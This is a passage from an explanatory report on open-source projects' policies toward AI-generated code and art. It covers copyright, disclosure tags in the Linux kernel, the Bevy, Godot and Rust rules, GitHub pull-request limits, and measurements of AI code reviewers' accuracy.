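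The developer worried about both the correctness and the copyright of these 20 lines. A test program could check their correctness for every 32-bit input. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, and a program that checked 50 million a second against the processor's own conversion would cover them all in under a minute and a half. Such a test cannot show where the lines came from. Replacing them with licensed code solved the copyright problem, as using a licensed asset does for art. The developer added that a person writing the same patch could also have copied from an incompatible source.

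Most fixes to an existing program resemble the 200 routine lines because they derive from code already in the project. A new picture usually has nothing in the project to derive from, so it resembles the other 20. This is probably the best argument for treating code and art differently, but it depends on what the tool was asked to do. If somebody uses AI to enlarge one of the photo viewer's own icons, the source is as clear as it is for the routine lines. Poly Haven's seamless textures also have a clear source, since they start from photoscans. Bevy's ban on modifying assets with generative AI may exclude this kind of work, and the argument about sources doesn't justify excluding it.

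Copying can also be easier to spot in a picture than in code. When Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, their complaint included generated pictures of Darth Vader and other characters that most people would recognise. Few maintainers could recognise somebody else's conversion routine by sight. Copying is harder to spot when a picture closely follows the work of an artist nobody on the project has heard of.

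The best-known American rulings don't remove this risk, because a project that merges a recognisable copy can't rely on a ruling that the training was lawful. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025, a federal judge held that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. The plaintiffs had not claimed that users received copies of their books. A Munich court did consider output in November 2025, and decided that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them.

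### Can a contributor vouch for the origin?

Open-source projects have always relied on contributors' word about where their work comes from. The Academy Software Foundation (ASWF), which hosts software for film production, requires contributors to sign a Developer Certificate of Origin. They state that they have the right to submit the work under the project's licence, either because they created at least part of it or because, as far as they know, it builds on suitably licensed work. ASWF holds the human who submits AI-assisted code fully responsible for it. The foundation notes that images, data sets and other assets may need separate policies, but it doesn't yet provide one.

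Contributors to the Defold game engine must declare that each contribution is their "original creation". *AI generated code in the Defold Game Engine codebase* asks how the project would know whether this is true, and notes that the engine also relies on many outside packages that may contain generated code. Someone who typed a single prompt can hardly declare the output their original creation, whether it is a function or a painting. Godot's *Pull request rules and guidelines* tell contributors that any code or assets taken from elsewhere, explicitly including AI-generated code, may be subject to other people's rights, and that they need to check the licence. Generated output doesn't come with a list of its sources, so a contributor may have no licence to check.

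Ragnar Random's "chain of custody" partly addresses this problem by asking for the model and its licence, so the next user knows which tool made the picture and on what terms. These details can't show which training images influenced the picture, or whether it resembles one of them too closely.

Depositphotos, a commercial picture library, explains in *Why don't you accept AI generated images from contributors* that it refuses these images partly because contributors' tools and training data are difficult to verify. It instead offers its own generator, built with a partner, which it says gives it full control over originality and compliance. Depositphotos has a commercial interest in this arrangement, but its reasoning is sound, though limited. An open-source project could similarly accept output only from models with documented, licensed training data. If it applied that rule to code as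 well, it would have to exclude the output of most of today's popular coding models.

### Do the same problems apply to code?

A software engineer in Blender's discussion was puzzled that colleagues acknowledge the ethical problems of image generation but not of code generation. The engineer argued that both violate licences and harm the environment and culture, so Blender should accept neither. The pragmatist who called AI art obvious replied that nobody could enforce such a rule for code, and that the real problem for Blender was bad contributions from people who don't understand what they submit.

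That reply doesn't answer the ethical objection, though it does explain why a project might not bother with a ban. Generated code comes from the same training data whether or not anyone can recognize it as generated. And if recognition were the deciding factor, the case for refusing generated art would weaken as image models improve.

The engineer is largely right about training and consent. Much of the code that companies trained on was public under open-source licences, so programmers have a different complaint from painters, but they still have one because most of those licences at least require credit. A project that refuses generated art because companies trained on people's work without asking has to explain why it accepts generated code, or admit that it values the code more.

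That admission may be reasonable. A maintainer who turns down a generated chime can find a free one elsewhere or release the viewer without a sound, but no library has a ready-made fix for the crash on an empty folder. Refusing generated code might therefore mean living with bugs, while a project loses little by refusing generated media and spares its artists something they strongly dislike.

The copyright risks of generated code and generated art overlap too much to justify separate rules. A self-contained generated algorithm of 300 lines may be riskier than a generated recolouring of the project's own logo. The second version of Blender's proposal is better on this point than the first, because its extra scrutiny depends on whether generated code builds on something the project already has. A project could apply the same test to textures and sounds. It would then accept the enlarged icon,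 ask where the conversion routine came from, and still reject most pictures made from a prompt alone.

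## Which rules and tools have reduced the burden?

Projects have tried to reduce the burden on reviewers with written rules, limits on who may open pull requests, and AI systems that do some of the reviewing. Researchers have counted the rules, but very few people have measured how much time any of these approaches saves. Most evidence about their effects comes from maintainers' own accounts.

### How common each kind of rule is

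*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) searched the contribution guidelines of 1,000 popular GitHub projects that were still active in 2026 and found that 118 had rules on AI as of May. Of these policies, 60 (51%) welcome AI-assisted contributions, 32 (27%) permit them without encouraging them, and 26 (22%) discourage them. Sixty call for disclosure, and 88 (74%) call for a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews the work and answers for it. The human-in-the-loop share is probably higher among policies that allow AI, since a ban makes such a clause mostly unnecessary.

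The categories are loose. The policies that discourage AI include those of the social network Mastodon, which generally doesn't encourage AI-assisted work, and the database tool PostgREST, which forbids it outright, so full bans make up less than 22%. The disclosure group includes the app framework Electron, which only encourages contributors to disclose AI use.

At the permissive end, the database project ClickHouse tells contributors they don't need to disclose AI use, because it regards AI as a normal tool, like a keyboard.

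LLVM lets contributors use any tool, but they count as the author and must be able to answer questions during review. They also label work that contains a lot of generated content, to help reviewers rather than to track which parts of the compiler an LLM wrote. Agents may not act in the project's spaces without a person's approval, and nobody may use AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue", which exist mainly to teach newcomers. A maintainer who suspects a violation can paste a standard reply asking the contributor to justify the change, so the contributor has to do the next piece of work. LLVM gives the example of a welcome pull request that includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves what a program does. A reviewer can rely on such a proof without knowing who or what wrote the code.

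Godot permits AI only for menial tasks. The browser engine Servo bans AI-generated code, documentation and issues. The catalogue Open Source Says No lists Servo's rule as last confirmed on 12 October 2026. In November, the catalogue listed 22 projects with bans, including the emulator QEMU and the programming language Zig. The Linux distribution Gentoo adopted a ban in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics.

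Some projects ban AI contributions more because of workload than principle. Immich, a popular program for managing photos and videos, asks people not to send LLM-generated pull requests because they tend to need a lot of back-and-forth. Even a list of add-ons for Anthropic's Claude does not accept pull requests made with AI, because too many were coming in.

### Why Bevy gave up its ban

Bevy's maintainers voted to ban all AI-generated contributions because of concerns about quality, ethics and legal risk, but the ban did not save them time. Reviewers could easily close a pull request if a newcomer disclosed AI use and the code was bad. But for other contributions, nobody could prove whether an LLM had been used. According to Bevy, reviewers then had to choose between accusing someone on very little evidence and accepting a denial they couldn't check. Someone falsely accused could lose both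 their work and their place in the community, and maintainers found these disputes exhausting.

The ban also gave contributors a reason to hide their AI use. Suppose a contributor has a good fix that an LLM helped to write, and reviewers have a one in twenty chance of noticing. If the contributor discloses the AI use, the project will reject the fix. If they keep quiet, the fix has a 95% chance of getting in. Bevy concluded that it had been punishing people for disclosing AI use rather than for using AI.

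QEMU's rule reduces the need for proof by having maintainers decline contributions they believe contain generated material. This saves an investigation but makes unfair rejections more likely.

Bevy now tolerates some AI use for code. Contributors must disclose it, understand every line and be able to explain the design. The project treats unconstructive negative comments about people who disclose AI use as harassment, which makes disclosure less risky. Nobody has to review AI-assisted work. This protects individual reviewers, but a pull request that one reviewer declines still has to wait for another.

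Bevy's account gives no counts of pull requests or review hours before and after the change. It is still fairly persuasive, because the maintainers had wanted the ban to work and remain wary of AI.

### The Linux kernel's disclosure tag

Projects that accept AI-assisted code can still have trouble getting contributors to disclose it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, kernel developers agreed in late 2025 that contributors should disclose their use of AI tools. Under the resulting rules, released with Linux 7.0, contributors should add an "Assisted-by" tag to each AI-assisted patch.

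In a July 2026 mailing-list reply, Corbet (2026) recalled two purposes for naming the model in the tag. Developers could find the commits a model might have tainted if a court ruled against it on copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. Corbet couldn't predict whether the name would ever be useful for either purpose. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, proposed dropping it, arguing that it gave software companies free advertising and added little information. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before applying patches.

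A September version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* asks only for "Assisted-by: LLM", without a model name. In the discussion of this change, *Re: coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, the developer Vlastimil Babka had already objected more broadly that the tag penalised honest contributors, because others could deny using an LLM even when a patch had many signs of it.

Many contributors seem to have left the tag out. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 carried it, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others ignored it.

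If AI had helped with 30% of the commits, then out of every 100, 10 would carry the tag, 20 would be AI-assisted but untagged, and 70 would be human work. A reviewer who assumed that a person wrote every untagged patch would be wrong about 20 of the 90, or 22%.

In October, Sasha Levin, who had submitted the LLM-written patch that lost a performance marker, proposed removing the requirement. Another developer, Laurent Pinchart, replied that the project still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel, rejected rules against particular tools and argued that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

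By early November, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer included the tag. The submitter must still review all generated code, take full responsibility for it and personally add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies their right to submit it. The document says maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes, so it also tells AI tools that look for bugs to try to reproduce each non-trivial one, write and test a fix, and state what they could not test.

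Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report of a meeting where they agreed that this information belongs in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Pinchart (2026) quotes an earlier version of this idea from another developer, who thought reviewers needed to know what the LLM had done, not just that someone had used one. The cover letter gives reviewers this information without adding a label to the code's permanent history.

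The blog's author objects that nobody will be able to trace later defects to generated code, and that companies could take the kernel's code without following the GPL. The first objection is fair, though a tag that many people omit would not have helped much with tracing. The second is overstated, because the kernel also contains decades of code that people wrote before LLMs existed.

It is less clear whether disclosure improves a review. The maintainer who accepted Levin's patch might have read it more closely if he had known its origin. But in the Microsoft experiment, a note about AI use made no detectable difference to the reviews.

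### Godot and the fix it turned away

In June 2026, Godot announced that contributors would have to write all substantial code themselves. They may use AI for menial things such as code completion, search patterns and find-and-replace, and must disclose when they use it to write code. The project already banned accounts automatically for using autonomous agents or submitting vibe-coded work. Under a separate rule, anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs the maintainers' explicit permission before proposing a new feature or a major restructuring. They can start with bug fixes and documentation.

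The rule for newcomers applies no matter how they wrote the code, and a maintainer can check it against the contributor's record. It also covers the kinds of change that usually take longest to review. The ban on generated code has the same enforcement problem as Bevy's did.

Godot gives two main reasons for wanting human authors. The first is that contributors must be able and willing to fix their code later, and the project doesn't trust heavy users of AI to understand their code well enough. The second is that reviewers can't mentor a future maintainer if their feedback only goes to an LLM. Shen and Tamkin's trial offers some support for the first reason, since participants who had the AI write everything did worse on the quiz than those without AI. But the two who questioned the AI until they understood its code did best of all, so whether someone used AI is only a rough guide to how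 well they understand their code.

De Icaza ran into this rule with a small bug fix that his team had already used in production. He sent it to Godot as a trial, since the team had built and tested 60 to 80 improvements in its own copy of the engine. He disclosed how he had used AI, and by his account Godot rejected the fix for breaking its guidelines. The team now keeps such patches to itself. AI has made a private copy easy to maintain, so this doesn't slow the team down, but other Godot users don't get the fixes.

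In this case the rule probably hurt Godot somewhat. An author with decades of experience could presumably correct any problems in a small fix, and use in production is better evidence that a fix works than most pull requests offer. De Icaza argues that projects should ask whether a contributor understands the problem, has tested the fix and can discuss it in review.

But finding that out for each contributor would take reviewers' time, which Godot lacks. It might not have had time for the other fixes anyway. At 45 minutes each, reviewing 60 to 80 of them would take 45 to 60 hours. A quicker compromise would be to let people with a good record of merged work use AI as they see fit. Godot already counts merged pull requests, so this would need little extra judgement. It would not help an expert who is new to the project, but that person could earn the exception with a few handwritten fixes.

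### Rust's experiment

Rust allows LLM-created code in its main repository as an experiment, with disclosure and five conditions. A reviewer must agree in advance to look at the pull request, and newcomers must have already spoken to that reviewer. The change must be non-critical, meaning it is extremely unlikely to weaken Rust's safety guarantees. For example, a link checker is probably fine, but the part of the compiler that handles types probably isn't. Members of the Rust organisation may depart from this condition, though the policy strongly discourages it.

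The code must also meet at least the usual standard of quality and come with tests for every edge case the author or reviewer can think of. The Rust project expects more tests than it does for handwritten code, because LLMs make tests easier to write. If the part of the program being changed has no test suite, the author must write one or close the pull request. The author and reviewer also commit to understanding the code fully.

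Requiring contributors to find a reviewer before they submit probably does the most to limit the workload. If ten reviewers each agree to take one LLM-created pull request a month, contributors can submit only ten a month, even if their agents could produce a thousand. Arranging the review also takes some time, but a reviewer can turn down an unwanted idea before reading 500 lines of code.

Rust also has a "circuit breaker", meant to stop generated code from overwhelming the codebase and to keep LLMs from becoming a practical requirement for contributors. If LLMs created more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week window, the project stops merging new ones for at least ten days and until the share falls below half. The rule counts only merged pull requests, so a large number of bad, unmerged ones would not trigger it.

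Rust admits that it can't enforce many of its rules. They are meant to remove plausible deniability, so that people must either follow a clear rule or knowingly break it. Lying about LLM use leads to a warning and, if repeated, possibly a ban. For minor violations of other rules, the policy recommends telling the author what to correct. Bevy's old ban on generated code left honest contributors worse off than successful liars, while Rust's rules at least give honest contributors a way to get such code merged.

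To judge the experiment, Rust labels these pull requests and posts them to a private channel, where members discuss whether people are doing useful work with LLMs, learning, and coming back to contribute. Those are sensible things to track, but they don't include reviewers' hours. Comparing review time per merged change with and without the label would show more directly whether the experiment saves work.

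### What a maintainer can check

Some rules are much easier to apply than others:

| Rule | What the maintainer needs to know | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| No generated code | Who or what wrote it | Usually only if the contributor admits it |
| Disclose any AI use | Whether the contributor left something out | Usually only if the contributor admits it |
| Contributors must understand their code | Whether they can explain and repair it | Ask them, though an LLM may supply the answer |
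| A reviewer must agree in advance | Whether anyone agreed | Ask the reviewer |
| No large changes from newcomers | How many pull requests they have had merged | Look at their record |
| A limit on open pull requests | How many they have open | GitHub counts them |

Enforcing a rule that contributors must understand their patches takes time, but the maintainer also learns something about the patch. If a maintainer asks why the photo viewer deletes a picture before choosing the next one to show, the answer may reveal the crash on the last picture, which the maintainer wouldn't discover by asking whether Claude wrote the function.

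This favours judging code by accountability rather than provenance. But neither does much about volume, because the maintainer has to look at the pull request before asking anything. The last three rules in the table can prevent a review from starting.

### Limits on opening pull requests

In February, GitHub (2026) introduced settings that let a project accept pull requests only from collaborators or turn them off. In June, GitHub (2026) added a limit on how many pull requests each person without write access can have open at once. Pull requests that an agent opens on someone's behalf count toward that person's limit, but drafts don't, and maintainers can exempt people they trust.

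The limit would have stopped the account that sent DataFusion 12 pull requests in under three hours. At 45 minutes each, all 12 would take nine hours to review, but with a limit of two, maintainers would have only an hour and a half of review. But the contributor can open another pull request as soon as a maintainer closes one, so the limit controls the length of the queue more than the total amount of work. It also does little when many people each send one pull request. Someone can also stay within a limit of two in each of 20 projects and still have 40 open. GitHub acknowledges this problem and is exploring controls that work across projects.

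GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes a maintainer of the agent platform AutoGPT, who says the limit has made the team want to review again because they know that nobody has just opened five or ten bad pull requests. A maintainer of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs and Linux, welcomes getting a manageable number of pull requests from each person. GitHub chose these comments to promote its own feature, and neither maintainer says how many hours it saved. A month after curl introduced its own limit, Stenberg was still spending more time than usual on reviewing, though he might have spent even more without it.

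Stricter barriers can save more time but also keep out people who would have stayed. GitHub's earlier post on the Eternal September mentions Vouch, a system that lets people participate only after trusted maintainers vouch for them. GitHub makes its own controls optional because it accepts that restrictions can hurt well-meaning first-time contributors most.

With the earlier illustrative numbers, turning away 100 newcomers saves 75 hours of reviewing. If one in 20 of them would have stayed and each saved the project 30 hours, the project loses 150 hours of future help. If only one in 200 would have stayed, it loses 15 hours. So the same barrier could suit a project that receives mostly drive-by submissions but harm one whose newcomers often come back. GitHub is planning a less drastic option that would automatically lift the limit for people with, for instance, one merged pull request or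 an older account.

### How many bugs do AI reviewers catch?

AI review has been measured better than the other rules and tools, though only in one system. Sashiko reviews patches sent to several of the Linux kernel's mailing lists. *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (Stoakes, 2026) quotes in full the March 2026 announcement by its developer, Roman Gushchin of Google. Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent kernel bugs. Developers who fix a bug often name the earlier change that caused it, so he could check whether Sashiko would have caught the bug in time. With the Gemini 3.1 Pro model, it found 53% of the bugs, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier.

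The test included only bugs that human reviewers had missed before merging, 1,000 in all, so the result can't show that Sashiko reviews better than people do. It does suggest that an AI reviewer can find many of the bugs that people miss, even though some in the set were nearly impossible to spot by reading code. The figure comes from Sashiko's own developer, and newer models may do better.

Gushchin had no comparable number for false alarms. After reading a number of reviews, he judged that Sashiko was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes too picky. Stoakes, who helps maintain the kernel's memory management, found it confused quite often, and noisier than a different set of prompts running on Claude. Yet it had also found bugs in Stoakes's own patches. Another kernel developer, pbonzini (2026), reported in *Everyone insane or what?* that most of the colleagues consulted found the false alarms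 acceptable. Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one set of pbonzini's own patches, including a few small bugs. pbonzini adds that human reviewers also ask about things that turn out to be fine, but people call those questions rather than false alarms.

### False alarms and time

The memory management developers disagreed about whether to make Sashiko's reviews mandatory. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), whose author works on Linux at Microsoft, supporters cited a hit rate of about 60%. Stoakes objected that this was the share of reviews containing a real bug, not the share of comments that were right.

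The hit rate per review can be much higher than the share of comments that are correct. The analysis covers 466 findings in 204 reviews, or a little over two per review. Suppose ten reviews contain two comments each, and six of the reviews have one comment that identifies a real bug while the other four have none. The hit rate per review is 60%, but only six of the 20 comments, or 30%, are correct.

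Whether it is enough for 30% of comments to be right depends on how long each comment takes to check. Suppose catching a bug before the merge saves two hours of later work. If each comment takes 20 minutes to check, a maintainer spends 200 minutes on ten comments and saves 360 by catching the three real bugs, a net saving of 160 minutes. If the comments concern subtle timing problems that take an hour each to check, the maintainer spends 600 minutes to save the same 360. More than half of those comments would have to be right for checking them to save time.

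Some comments are accurate but unwelcome. In the Microsoft developer's analysis, 72% of findings concerned the submitted patch, 12% its interaction with existing code, and 9% bugs that were there before, while the rest fitted no category. The older bugs were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average. In the photo viewer, someone who corrects a typo in the delete function might learn that the function also crashes on the last picture. The report is useful to the project, but it leaves the contributor with somebody else's bug to deal with. The analysis found almost no repeated findings across reviews, so repetition added little noise. It did not check whether the findings were correct.

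Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the kernel developers have since secured a budget for AI review and now run several leading models on each patch to weed out invented problems.

For example, if 30 of 100 findings are right, and a second model confirms 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, 24 right and 21 wrong findings remain. About 53% of the remaining findings are then right, which would be just enough for the maintainer who needs an hour for each. The second model would also dismiss six real bugs. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the second one will remove fewer false alarms.

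Today's tools may need less filtering. Nearly all the findings that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl in November described something real. The service examined existing code, not new patches, so this result doesn't apply directly to patch review, but it suggests that Sashiko's results from the spring are out of date.

None of these figures measures how much time maintainers save. De Icaza writes that AI reviews of incoming patches routinely find design flaws and rare side effects that would take him hours to trace by hand. He pays for the tools himself and runs them on his own changes too. His account is one expert's impression, and he can probably dismiss a false alarm faster than most people.

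The closest thing to a measured effect comes from the company that doubled its output. As automated review spread there, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, and reverts did not become more common. The company may have saved reviewing time this way, but so much else changed over the same period that the study can't isolate the effect of the AI reviewers.

### Why Rust treats AI reviews as advice

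Under Rust's policy, a team can't merge or reject a change based only on an LLM's review. The team may exempt some code from review, but where it requires review, a person must do it. Review bots need a maintainer's approval and a clearly marked account that individual users can block. A bot's comment can't hold up a pull request until a human reviewer endorses it and takes responsibility for the analysis.

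Sashiko's results support this caution. It missed 47% of the bugs in Gushchin's test, so a clean report is weak evidence that a patch is sound. And if many of its comments are wrong, automatically blocking every patch it criticises would force contributors to dispute those comments or change correct code. Rust is also particularly exposed to errors in LLM-written code, because its safety guarantees are hard to test and LLMs produce plausible code.

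More accurate AI reviewers would weaken that argument, but Rust's other reasons would remain. The project wants its members to keep a shared understanding of the code, and people don't gain that when one model writes a patch and another approves it. It also doesn't want contributors to need an LLM, which could mean having to pay for one.

LLVM is stricter in one respect, since it bans review tools that publish comments without a person checking them first. This spares contributors the false alarms, but someone on the project has to read the comments before they go out. Who receives a review therefore matters as much as how accurate it is. Gushchin planned to let each part of the kernel choose whether Sashiko's emails go only to the patch's author or to maintainers as well. If the author gets them first, only the author spends 20 minutes on a false alarm.

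Contributors can get much the same benefit by running an AI review privately before they submit. Rust allows this without disclosure, as long as contributors still review the code themselves.
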